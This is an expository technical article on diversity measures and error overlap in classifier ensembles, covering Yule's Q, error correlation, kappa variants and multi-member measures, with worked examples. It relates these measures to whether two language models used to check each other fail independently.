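# Diversity measures and error decompositions for classifier ensembles, and what they say about whether two AI models fail independently

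## Classifier ensembles and what it means for two models to fail independently

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as benign or malignant for a tumour, or A to D for a multiple-choice question. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, whose outputs are combined into one answer. The usual method is majority vote, which picks the label that most members chose. Ensemble theory describes when the combined answer is more accurate than the members' own answers, and by how much.

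Much of the theory concerns how the members' mistakes overlap. Three copies of one classifier vote as a single copy would, so a vote can help only if the members sometimes err on different inputs. Researchers call this property diversity. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten statistics for measuring it and noted that it had no accepted formal definition.

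Developers now routinely have one language model check another's output, so overlapping mistakes matter even when models don't vote. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that every such arrangement assumes the two models fail differently. If both accept the same false claim, the check won't catch it.

### Why a vote can beat its members

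The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. If every voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' successes are statistically independent, then the majority of an odd number of voters becomes more likely to be right as voters are added, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. This is because the share of correct votes, like the share of heads in many tosses of a biased coin, settles near the probability that each voter is right, which is above one half.

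Three voters are enough to see the effect. Let each be right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216
- exactly two right: 3 × (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.432

The sum is 0.648, so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. If the three voters are identical, they are all right together or all wrong together, and the vote stays at 60%. For L independent voters of accuracy p, the same reasoning gives the binomial formula

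P(majority right) = sum over all k > L/2 of C(L, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(L − k),

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the L voters are right. At 60% accuracy, five independent voters reach 68.3% and nine reach 73.3%. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, quote the case of 21 independent voters whose majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time, which is what the formula gives when each voter is wrong 30% of the time. The formula is just as effective in the other direction. Three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

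Brown and colleagues trace the best-known statement about neural network ensembles to Hansen and Salamon, who wrote in 1990 that a majority vote beats every member if and only if the members are accurate (better than guessing) and diverse (they make different errors). Their argument used the binomial formula, which assumes that the members err independently. Without that assumption the claim is false. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed every way in which three classifiers can each get exactly six of ten items right. There are 28 such patterns, and the accuracy of the vote ranges from 40% to 90%. In the best pattern, exactly two members are right on nine of the items. In the worst, all three are right on four items and only one is right on each of the other six, so the vote is wrong on all six. The members of that worst ensemble are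 better than guessing and make different errors, yet the vote is less accurate than each of them. Twelve of the 28 patterns beat the 64.8% that independent voters would reach, so independence is not the best case.

The ensemble gain is the ensemble's accuracy minus either the accuracy of its best member or the average accuracy of its members. The two versions are equal in the ten-item patterns, where all members are equally accurate, but they can differ considerably for real models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of items, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is a gain of −6.2 percentage points over the best member. A majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right 70% of the time, would be right 95% of the time. The paper attributes the loss to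 errors that the models share, but weak members can also pull a vote below the best model, and the size of the loss is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

### The correctness record and the two-by-two table

To study overlap, researchers usually record only whether a classifier gets each item right and discard the rest of its output. They run it on a labeled test set and write a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. This list is the model's correctness record. Kuncheva and Whitaker call it the oracle output because only someone who already knows the true labels can produce it.

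Two correctness records over the same N items sort the items into four groups:

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 right** | N11 | N10 |
| **Model 1 wrong** | N01 | N00 |

Everything else in this section comes from these four counts. Model 1's error rate is p1 = (N01 + N00)/N, and model 2's is p2 = (N10 + N00)/N. The joint failure rate, which the older literature calls the double fault, is N00/N. Disagreement is the share of items on which exactly one model is right, (N10 + N01)/N. Once the two error rates are known, a single further number fixes the whole table. For instance,

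disagreement = p1 + p2 − 2 × (joint failure rate).

Two models have marginally independent failures when

joint failure rate = p1 × p2

over the whole test distribution. There is an equivalent definition in terms of information: learning that model 1 failed on an item does not change the probability that model 2 failed on it. Here are three pairs of models that are all 60% accurate, with counts out of 100 items. The first two are examples from Kuncheva and colleagues.

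| Pair | Both right | Only model 1 right | Only model 2 right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Failures avoid each other | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Identical records | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If two models each fail on 40% of cases and their failures are independent, they fail together on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. The actual rate of joint failure can be lower or higher. For models with error rates p1 and p2, it cannot exceed the smaller of the two, or fall below p1 + p2 − 1 when that number is positive. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, and the weaker checker exposes nine out of ten of the better one's errors by disagreeing with it. At worst, both accept the same false claim 5% of the time, and the weaker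 checker exposes none of the better one's errors. Each checker's accuracy is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the accuracy figures alone which case applies.

The phrase "over the whole test distribution" matters because failures can be independent among items of equal difficulty and still be correlated across all items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in the errors of models making rough numerical estimates.

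### Disagreement, separate teams and different wrong answers

How often two models disagree depends heavily on their error rates, so frequent disagreement is not a reliable sign of independence. Two models that fail independently and have error rates of 5% each disagree on 9.5% of items. If one model has a 30% error rate, another has a 10% error rate, and the worse model fails on every item the better one fails on, they disagree on 20% of items. Yet their failures overlap as much as the error rates permit, with both failing on 10% of items, where independence would give 3%. Two models with 50% accuracy that disagree on every item are also dependent, because you can infer from one model's result whether the other was right.

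Separate development is also a poor guide to whether programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested engineers' hope that programs written by different people from the same specification would fail independently. Students at two universities, instructed not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a radar target. In 1984 the researchers ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the other 21 were each right more than 99% of the time. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 that the individual failure rates would predict under independence. Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one programmer checked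 only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Those programmers had not communicated with one another, but that is not enough to make failures independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence each other can still have correlated votes, because common causes act on all of them. For example, jurors may hear the same misleading witness or share the same concepts and methods. Such causes usually increase the correlation, since an error by one voter makes it more likely that the evidence was bad.

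Failing on different items is also easily confused with giving different wrong answers. A correctness record has a 0 for every wrong answer, whichever one it was. Two models could fail on exactly the same questions but choose different wrong options every time. Their failures would be completely dependent, though comparing their answers would show that at least one model was wrong each time. On true-or-false questions, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, however independent their failures are. The two properties therefore need separate measures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) relies in its main multiple-choice analysis on how often two models agree when both err, which doesn't measure how often both err. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) computes joint failure and agreement on the wrong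 answer separately.

### Predicting a gain and detecting dependence

A diversity measure can be used to answer two different questions. Someone building an ensemble wants to know whether a better score goes with a larger ensemble gain. Someone relying on two models to fail independently wants to know whether the measure reveals a joint failure rate different from p1 × p2. The literature tends to merge these questions, understandably, since Condorcet's theorem assumes independence and derives a gain from it. But a measure that fails to predict ensemble gain can still reliably detect dependent failure.

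We often need to detect dependence even when no vote is taken. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different microprocessors and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. The important quantity here is how often both programs go wrong together in a way that the comparison misses, since there is no combined answer whose accuracy could improve. An engineer who estimates the chance of a double failure as p1 × p2 has assumed independence. Much the same problem arises when one language model checks another's claims.

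Diversity measures have a discouraging record of predicting ensemble gains. When Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 three-member ensembles on breast cancer data, none of their ten measures had a rank correlation above 0.38, in absolute value, with the majority vote's improvement over the best member. They doubted that the measures were of practical use for designing ensembles, but still recommended one of them, the Q statistic, partly because it is zero when failures are independent. That property is useful for detecting dependence, even though Q correlates only weakly with ensemble gain.

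The list of 28 patterns that Kuncheva and colleagues compiled contains a small demonstration of how far apart the two questions are. Here are three of the patterns, again with three members that each get six of ten items right:

| Ensemble | All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
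| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |

Every pair of members within ensembles A, B and C has the same two-by-two table: both are right on four items, both are wrong on two, only the first is right on two, and only the second is right on two. Any statistic computed from pairs of correctness records must therefore have the same value for all three ensembles, so it cannot predict whether voting will lower accuracy by 20 points, leave it unchanged or raise it by 20 points. But if the ten items represent the whole test distribution, both members of a pair fail on 20% of items, whereas independence requires 16%, so pairwise statistics can correctly show dependence in all three ensembles.

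Kuncheva and Whitaker observed that accurate ensembles tend to have a low joint failure rate because their members have few failures to share. In their later experiments, the joint failure rate was among the measures most closely tied to the accuracy of the vote. On its own, though, it cannot establish independence. A joint failure rate of 4% could come from two independent models with 20% error rates or from two identical models with 4% error rates.

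## Measures of overlap between two models' errors

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 test items. Model 1 gets 100 of them wrong and model 2 gets 50 wrong, so their error rates are 10% and 5%. If they failed independently, they would share about 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 failures. They actually share 20:

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 right** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
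| **Model 1 wrong** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Researchers commonly use five statistics to summarize such a table:

| Measure | Formula | Range | Value under independence | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate (double fault) | N00/N | 0 to 1 | p1p2, here 0.5% | 2% |
| Disagreement | (N10 + N01)/N | 0 to 1 | p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1), here 14% | 11% |
| Yule's Q | (N11N00 − N01N10)/(N11N00 + N01N10) | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
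| Error correlation, ρ | (N11N00 − N01N10)/√(product of the two row totals and two column totals) | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement) | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.21 |

All five values describe the same 20 shared failures, but a reader would probably call the dependence strong from Q alone and weak from kappa alone.

### Joint failures and disagreement

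Kuncheva and Whitaker trace the joint failure rate to Giacinto and Roli, who used it in 2001 to pick the least related classifiers from a pool. The rate depends heavily on the models' accuracy. Two independent models with error rates of 30% each fail together on 9% of items, but with error rates of 3% each they fail together on only 0.09%.

Dividing the joint failure rate by the better model's error rate gives the share of that model's errors that the other model also makes. For tasks with two possible answers, Gorbett and colleagues use this ratio to calculate the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. In the example, model 1 shares 20 of model 2's 50 errors, so comparing their answers exposes the other 30, or 60%. If the models' errors were independent, the comparison would expose 90%.

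The 11% disagreement in the example means little without the 14% expected under independence, because disagreement also depends on accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about raw agreement, which is high for any two accurate models because both are usually right.

### Yule's Q

The statistician George Udny Yule proposed Q in 1900 and named it after the initial of Adolphe Quetelet. Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, says that he did not derive the formula from any deeper principle. He simply wrote down an expression that met his requirements, including that it be zero under independence. In the example,

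Q = (870 × 20 − 80 × 30)/(870 × 20 + 80 × 30) = 15,000/19,800 = 0.76.

The odds ratio gives the clearest view of what Q measures. On items that model 1 gets wrong, model 2 has 20 failures to 80 successes, which is odds of 0.25. On items that model 1 gets right, model 2 has 30 failures to 870 successes, which is odds of about 0.034. The odds are 7.25 times as high when model 1 has failed. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, writes Q as

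Q = (odds ratio − 1)/(odds ratio + 1),

which turns a number between zero and infinity into one between −1 and 1.

Changes in accuracy affect Q only if they change the odds ratio. Yule showed that multiplying a whole row or column of the table by any factor leaves Q the same, and he thought this property especially important. His example was a hospital that gives a new remedy to a growing share of its patients, starting with only a few, while the death rates of treated and untreated patients stay constant. Q stays constant too, but the ordinary correlation between treatment and recovery rises and then falls, even though the remedy works equally well throughout.

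Yule admitted that he could find no simple meaning for Q's denominator, and by 1912 he was inclined to prefer a related coefficient, which replaces the odds ratio in the formula above with its square root. This coefficient equals the correlation the two attributes would have if each occurred half the time and the odds ratio stayed the same. For the two models it is 0.46. Another drawback of Q is that it reaches 1 when either disagreement cell is empty, which can happen by chance in a small test set.

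### Error correlation

The error correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists of 1s and 0s. It is easiest to derive if 1 stands for a failure, but swapping the 1s and 0s in both lists doesn't change the result.

Let E1 be 1 when model 1 fails and 0 otherwise, and define E2 in the same way for model 2. The average of E1 is p1, and its variance is p1(1 − p1). The product E1 × E2 is 1 only when both models fail, so its average is the joint failure rate, which we can call J. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is J − p1p2. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

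ρ = (J − p1p2)/√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)),

and rearranging gives

J = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

In the example, p1p2 is 0.5% and the correlation term is 0.23 × 6.5% = 1.5%. Together they give the observed 2%. If two yes-or-no variables have zero correlation, they are independent, because zero correlation means J = p1p2, which is the definition of marginally independent failures. This does not hold for variables in general.

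If two models fail independently, ρ stays at zero however accurate they are. When failures are dependent, the effect of accuracy on ρ depends on what else stays constant. Suppose two equally accurate models keep the same Q of 0.76 as their error rates fall:

| Error rate of each model | ρ | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 3.6% | 3.6 |
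| 1% | 0.06 | 0.065% | 6.5 |

So a fall in ρ can accompany a growing gap between the actual joint failure rate and the product of the two models' error rates. If ρ stayed at 0.23 instead, two models with 1% error rates would fail together on 0.24% of items, 24 times the independent rate, so even a modest correlation can make a large difference when failures are rare.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. To apply it to correctness records, count the models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. They do so on 89% of items in the example. Independent models with the same error rates would agree on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%, so

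κ = (0.89 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86) = 0.03/0.14 = 0.21.

Equivalently, kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected under independence. Here that is 1 − 0.11/0.14, or about 0.21, so the two models disagree about a fifth less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Kappa changes with accuracy even if disagreement stays the same. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* gives examples in which two raters agree on 80% of cases. If their ratings are treated as records of whether two models were correct, kappa is 0.58 when both models are 60% accurate, 0.52 at 70% and 0.38 at 80%. At 90% accuracy kappa would be −0.11, because two such models can disagree on 20% of items only if they never fail together. The article does not treat this as a reason to discard kappa, whose purpose is to adjust for chance agreement. The adjustment is useful for detecting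 dependence, because a disagreement of 20% is much less than expected from two independent models with 60% accuracy, and slightly more than expected from two with 90% accuracy.

### One free number

Since one number fixes the whole table once the error rates are known, J is enough to fill in every cell. As shares of all items, the cells are:

- both wrong: J
- only model 1 wrong: p1 − J
- only model 2 wrong: p2 − J
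- both right: 1 − p1 − p2 + J

The second and third lines add up to the formula for disagreement, p1 + p2 − 2J, which gives 0.11 in the example. If you put the four expressions into the numerator of Q and ρ, most terms cancel:

(1 − p1 − p2 + J) × J − (p1 − J)(p2 − J) = J − p1p2.

This is the excess of joint failures over the independent rate, 1.5% of items in the example. Kappa also depends on it, since

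κ = 2(J − p1p2)/(p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)).

Here is how the measures move together when the error rates stay at 10% and 5% and only the number of shared failures changes:

| Shared failures per 1,000 items | Q | ρ | Kappa | Disagreement | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 11% | 2% |
| 35 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 8% | 3.5% |
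| 50 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 5% | 5% |

Any entry in a row is enough to work out the others, but the measures scale differently. Going from 20 to 35 shared failures doubles the excess from 15 to 30, which doubles ρ and kappa but raises Q only from 0.76 to 0.94. This is because, as Warrens shows, ρ and kappa are linear functions of the observed agreement when error rates are fixed, and Q is not.

If pairs of models have the same two error rates, all five measures rank them in the same order of overlap, with lower disagreement counting as more overlap. The choice of measure matters only when you compare pairs with different accuracies.

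### How far the error rates limit the overlap

The first and last rows of the table above are the extremes that error rates of 10% and 5% allow, because the joint failure rate always satisfies

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p1, p2).

The upper bound holds because each model's failures include the shared ones. The lower bound holds because the share of items on which at least one model fails, p1 + p2 − J, cannot exceed 1. These are the Fréchet bounds, which Weisstein states in *Fréchet Bounds* for any two random variables with known individual distributions. The lower bound is usually zero for accurate models but can be above zero for inaccurate ones. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of language models both accept a false claim. In just over half of the pairs, the models answered yes so often that their error rates on false claims added up to more than 100%, so some overlap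 was unavoidable.

Putting the upper bound into the formula for ρ gives the largest correlation that the error rates allow:

ρmax = (min(p1, p2) − p1p2)/√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)) = 0.045/0.0654 = 0.69.

Two models can therefore have a correlation of 1 only if their error rates are equal. The lowest possible correlation in the example is just −0.08. Accurate models rarely fail, so even if they never fail together, their rate of joint failure is only slightly lower than it would be if they failed independently. Kuncheva derived the corresponding limit for kappa in *A Bound on Kappa-Error Diagrams for Analysis of Classifier Ensembles*. If the average error rate e of two models is at most one half, kappa cannot be below −e/(1 − e). This minimum is −1 when e is 50%, −0.25 when it is 20% and about −0.05 when it is 5%. A pair reaches the minimum only if the models have equal error rates and share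 no failures. Kuncheva thought this unlikely in practice, and ensembles trained on 31 data sets were usually far from the limit.

The maximum value of ρ differs from pair to pair, so Gorbett and colleagues also divide ρ by that maximum, ρmax. In the example, this gives 0.23/0.69 = 1/3, so the excess of 15 shared failures is a third of the largest possible excess, 45. Warrens proves that dividing kappa by its own maximum gives the same result, 0.21/0.64 = 1/3. Psychologists call this number Loevinger's H and use it to analyze test questions. Q doesn't need this correction because it can reach 1 and −1 whatever the error rates are. No linear function of agreement, such as ρ or kappa, can reach both limits for all error rates and also be zero under independence. Warrens suggests that this may be why statisticians have proposed so many coefficients for a two-by-two table.

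Whether a measure should reach 1 when accuracies differ depends partly on its purpose. Suppose model 1 makes 100 errors and model 2 makes 50, all on inputs where model 1 also fails. Q and H are then 1, while ρ is 0.69. A value of 1 seems right if model 1 is checking model 2, because it exposes none of model 2's errors. But if model 2 is checking model 1, it still exposes 50 of model 1's errors, and a value of 1 would be misleading. Yule considered both kinds of coefficient legitimate.

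### When the measures rank pairs differently

Here is the pair from the running example next to two others, again with 1,000 items:

| Pair | Error rates | Shared failures | Q | ρ | Kappa | Disagreement | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% and 5% | 20 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 11% | 2% |
| B | 30% and 30% | 150 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 30% | 15% |
| C | 20% and 20% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32% | 4% |

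Pair A is the most dependent as measured by Q, but pair B is the most dependent as measured by ρ and kappa. The models in pair C fail exactly independently, yet they fail together twice as often as those in pair A. An engineer concerned with how often both models fail should therefore prefer A to C. Multiplying the two models' error rates gives the correct joint failure rate only for C.

Selecting test items can even move ρ and kappa in opposite directions. Suppose someone makes pair A's test set harder by keeping all 100 items that model 1 got wrong and a representative tenth of the 900 it got right. The new test set has 87 items that both models get right, 3 that only model 2 gets wrong, 80 that only model 1 gets wrong and 20 that both get wrong. Q stays at 0.76, but ρ rises from 0.23 to 0.26 and kappa falls from 0.21 to 0.16. Q is the safest of these measures when a test set contains too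 many items that one model fails, provided that the sampling depended only on that model's result.

Yule found similar reversals in records of smallpox patients. For each of three groups, he measured the association between vaccination and recovery:

| Patients | Excess of vaccinated recoveries over independence, as a share of patients | Q | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 0.046 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
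| Leicester | 0.027 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Two London hospitals | 0.062 | 0.80 | 0.41 |

Each column ranks the groups differently. Death and vaccination were both less common in Leicester than elsewhere, so the raw association figures were hard to compare. When Yule rescaled the Leicester and London tables to Sheffield's rates of vaccination and recovery, the correlations became 0.48 for Sheffield, 0.41 for Leicester and 0.34 for London, the same order as Q.

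In a recent study of language models, Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to judge whether claims are true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.42 for models from the same family and 0.35 for models from different families. Yet both members of a pair accepted a false claim slightly more often when they came from different families, 8.9% of the time against 8.4%. That difference is tiny compared with the range across individual pairs, 0.5% to 29%, and with another type of probe the pairs from different families did better on both measures. These results don't show that mixing families is harmful, but those from the first probe fit the identity for J, in which a lower ρ does not reduce joint failures if the error rates rise enough to offset it.

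Their comparison of probes with the models' written answers shows a larger effect in the other direction. With both methods set to accept the same share of claims, joint acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with probes. The error correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers. The probes had fewer joint failures because they were more accurate, not because their failures were more independent.

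### Two statistics called kappa

Papers on ensembles use the name kappa for two calculations that can give very different results. One compares the two models' correctness records, as above. The other compares the labels the models predict, so it can be calculated without knowing the correct labels.

In *Pruning Adaptive Boosting* (1997), Margineantu and Dietterich calculated kappa from the labels that classifiers assigned. They were looking for ways to discard members from ensembles built by AdaBoost, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight to examples that earlier ones got wrong. For each pair of classifiers, they counted how often one chose label i while the other chose label j. They took the share of items with matching labels as the observed agreement and calculated the expected agreement from how often each classifier used each label. They then plotted each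 pair as a point on a kappa-error diagram, with kappa on the horizontal axis and the pair's average error rate on the vertical axis. AdaBoost's pairs formed a diagonal cloud, from accurate pairs that agreed closely to inaccurate pairs that agreed less. Margineantu and Dietterich note that two classifiers have less room to disagree as they become more accurate.

Kappa on labels is not zero when failures are independent. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and two classifiers are each right 90% of the time on both labels, with independent failures. They choose the same label on 82% of items. If their labels were unrelated, they would match on 50%, so kappa on labels is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64. Kappa on correctness is 0 because the expected agreement on correctness is also 82%. If both classifiers were 60% accurate, kappa on labels would drop to 0.04 and kappa on correctness would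 still be 0.

Kappa on correctness can also be higher than kappa on labels. If two models fail on the same 20% of items but always choose different wrong labels, kappa on correctness is 1. If there are four labels and each model uses all four equally often, kappa on labels is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73. Goel and colleagues classify ordinary Cohen's kappa as a metric that doesn't adjust for accuracy, and "error consistency", their term for kappa on correctness, as one that does.

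Kuncheva reports that kappa-error diagrams have a similar shape with either version of kappa. But zero means something different in each version, and testing whether failures are independent requires kappa on correctness.

A formula in the literature adds to the confusion. Kuncheva and Whitaker's paper of 2003 prints an expression for pairwise kappa, numbered 17, that is equivalent to

2(J − p1p2)/(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)).

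Cohen's kappa has the same numerator as the printed formula, but its denominator is p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1), which is larger by (p1 − p2)². The two expressions are equal only when the models have equal error rates or fail independently. In the running example, the difference is negligible: the printed formula gives 0.218 and Cohen's kappa gives 0.214. But if the error rates are 30% and 5% and the worse model fails on every item the better one fails on, the printed formula gives 0.27 and Cohen's kappa gives 0.22. Warrens lists the printed expression as a separate coefficient, which Maxwell and Pilliner proposed in 1968. Kuncheva's later paper on kappa-error diagrams derives Cohen's formula from observed and expected agreement.

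## Measures for three or more models

Two models can produce four combinations of right and wrong on an item, three can produce eight, and ten can produce 1,024. The simplest way to handle a larger ensemble is to calculate a pairwise measure for every pair of members and average the results. Kuncheva and Whitaker also studied six measures that are calculated from the number of members that fail on each item, without comparing pairs. Four of the six depend only on the members' average accuracy and average pairwise disagreement.

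An example from their paper shows how much those two averages can miss. Three classifiers each get 18 of 30 items right, or 60%:

| Members that fail | Items |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Only model 1 | 2 |
| Only model 2 | 1 |
| Only model 3 | 7 |
| Models 1 and 2 | 8 |
| Models 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Models 2 and 3 | 3 |
| All three | 0 |

The average error correlation is −0.065, which suggests slightly more diversity than independent members would have. Yet the majority vote is right on only 17 items (56.7%), which is worse than each of its members and well below the 64.8% that three independent members would reach.

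### The six measures

Let L be the number of members, k the number that fail on a given item, and p̄ the members' average error rate, which equals the average of k/L over all items. Each member that fails on an item disagrees with each member that succeeds, so k(L − k) of the L(L − 1)/2 pairs disagree. The mean pairwise disagreement, D̄, is the average of this fraction over all items. In the example, 23 of the 30 items have one or two failures, and two of the three pairs disagree on each of them, so D̄ = (23/30) × (2/3) = 0.511.

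The entropy measure, E, is the average item score, where an item's score is the number of members in the minority, min(k, L − k), divided by its largest possible value, L/2 rounded down. An item scores 0 if all members succeed or all fail, and 1 if they split as evenly as possible. Here E is 23/30 = 0.767. Kuncheva and Whitaker credit the idea to Cunningham and Carney's *Diversity versus Quality in Classification Ensembles Based on Feature Selection* (2000), which proposed monitoring the entropy of the members' outputs. However, the formula for E has no logarithm and is not an entropy in the usual sense.

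The Kohavi-Wolpert variance, KW, is the average over items of

(k/L) × (1 − k/L).

In 1996, Ron Kohavi and David Wolpert used a more general expression to describe how much a classifier's predicted label varies when its training data changes. Kuncheva and Whitaker replaced the different training sets with the members of an ensemble, and the labels with right and wrong. Each split item in the example contributes (1/3) × (2/3) = 2/9, so KW = (23/30) × (2/9) = 0.170.

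The measure of difficulty, θ, is the variance across items of the share of members that classify an item correctly. It builds on an idea from Hansen and Salamon's *Neural Network Ensembles* (1990). The variance is high when some items are hard for every member and the rest are easy for every member, so a low θ means more diversity. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrate it with seven members that are each 60% accurate. θ is 0.240 if the members are identical, 0.034 if they fail independently, and 0.004 if their failures are spread almost evenly across the items. In the 30-item example, θ is 0.070.

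Fleiss's kappa, named after the statistician Joseph Fleiss, extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of raters:

κ = 1 − D̄/(2p̄(1 − p̄)).

The denominator is the disagreement expected between two independent members that both have the average error rate. In the example, κ = 1 − 0.511/0.48 = −0.065.

Generalized diversity, GD, comes from work on running several versions of a program side by side, and Partridge and Krzanowski (1997), in *Software Diversity*, presented it as a way to measure how well such versions cover for each other. Pick one failure at random from all the members' failures, then pick one of the other members at random. GD is the probability that this other member gets the item right. If J̄ is the joint failure rate averaged over all pairs,

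GD = 1 − J̄/p̄.

Of the example's 36 failures, 10 are on items where both other members are right and 26 are on items where only one of them is, so GD = (10 × 1 + 26 × 0.5)/36 = 0.639.

Coincident failure diversity (CFD) differs from GD only in how it weights the items. An item with three failures has three times the weight of an item with one failure in GD, but the same weight in CFD. If k of the L members fail on an item, and k is at least 1, the item's score is (L − k)/(L − 1), the share of a failed member's peers that are right. CFD is the average of these scores, and it is defined as 0 if no member ever fails. In the example, CFD = (10 × 1 + 13 × 0.5)/23 = 0.717. Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, attribute this measure to a 1995 paper by Krzanowski and Partridge.

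### Four measures that reduce to two averages

KW and D̄ are both averages of k(L − k), divided by different constants. KW divides by L² and D̄ divides by L(L − 1)/2, so

KW = D̄ × (L − 1)/(2L).

To find θ, note that a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The share of members that fail has the same variance as the share that succeed, so θ is the average of (k/L)² minus p̄². Multiplying out the definition of KW shows that KW is p̄ minus the average of (k/L)². When you add the two, the squared terms cancel, leaving θ + KW = p̄ − p̄², or

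θ = p̄(1 − p̄) − KW.

This is a case of the law of total variance. If you pick an item and a member at random, the outcome has variance p̄(1 − p̄). KW is the part that comes from differences between members on the same item, and θ is the part that comes from differences between items.

Fleiss's kappa is already written in terms of p̄ and D̄. For GD, average the formula disagreement = p1 + p2 − 2 × (joint failure rate) over all pairs. This gives D̄ = 2(p̄ − J̄), and therefore

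GD = (p̄ − J̄)/p̄ = D̄/(2p̄).

The table below compares the example with three members that are also 60% accurate but fail independently:

| Measure | Formula from p̄ and D̄ | 30-item example | Independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean disagreement, D̄ | | 0.511 | 0.480 |
| KW | D̄(L − 1)/(2L) | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| Fleiss's κ | 1 − D̄/(2p̄(1 − p̄)) | −0.065 | 0 |
| θ (lower is more diverse) | p̄(1 − p̄) − KW | 0.070 | 0.080 |
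| GD | D̄/(2p̄) | 0.639 | 0.600 |
| E | 3D̄/2, if L = 3 | 0.767 | 0.720 |
| CFD | none | 0.717 | 0.735 |
| Vote accuracy | none | 56.7% | 64.8% |

Kuncheva and Whitaker's paper prints 0.1704 for the entropy measure and 0.7767 for the variance (KW). The values are swapped and the larger one is misprinted, so the entropy measure should be 0.7667 and KW 0.1704. KW cannot be 0.7767 because a number of the form x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25.

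Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, derived equivalent formulas for these four measures, mean disagreement and the mean joint failure rate. Their formulas depend only on the average accuracy and the sum of k² over all items. (The one for θ is too large by a factor of L.) For a given average accuracy, that sum is smallest when the same number of members fail on every item, so all six measures then indicate the greatest diversity. Usually no ensemble can achieve this exactly, because the number of failures per item would have to be a fraction. For example, seven members with an average accuracy of 60% would need 2.8 failures on every item.

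The identities explain a result that Kuncheva and Whitaker found by experiment. They listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each get 18 of 30 items right and calculated ten diversity measures for each. All the measures except Q and CFD ranked the 563 ensembles in the same order or its reverse. These eight must agree in this way when the three members are equally accurate, because each is then a function of D̄ alone.

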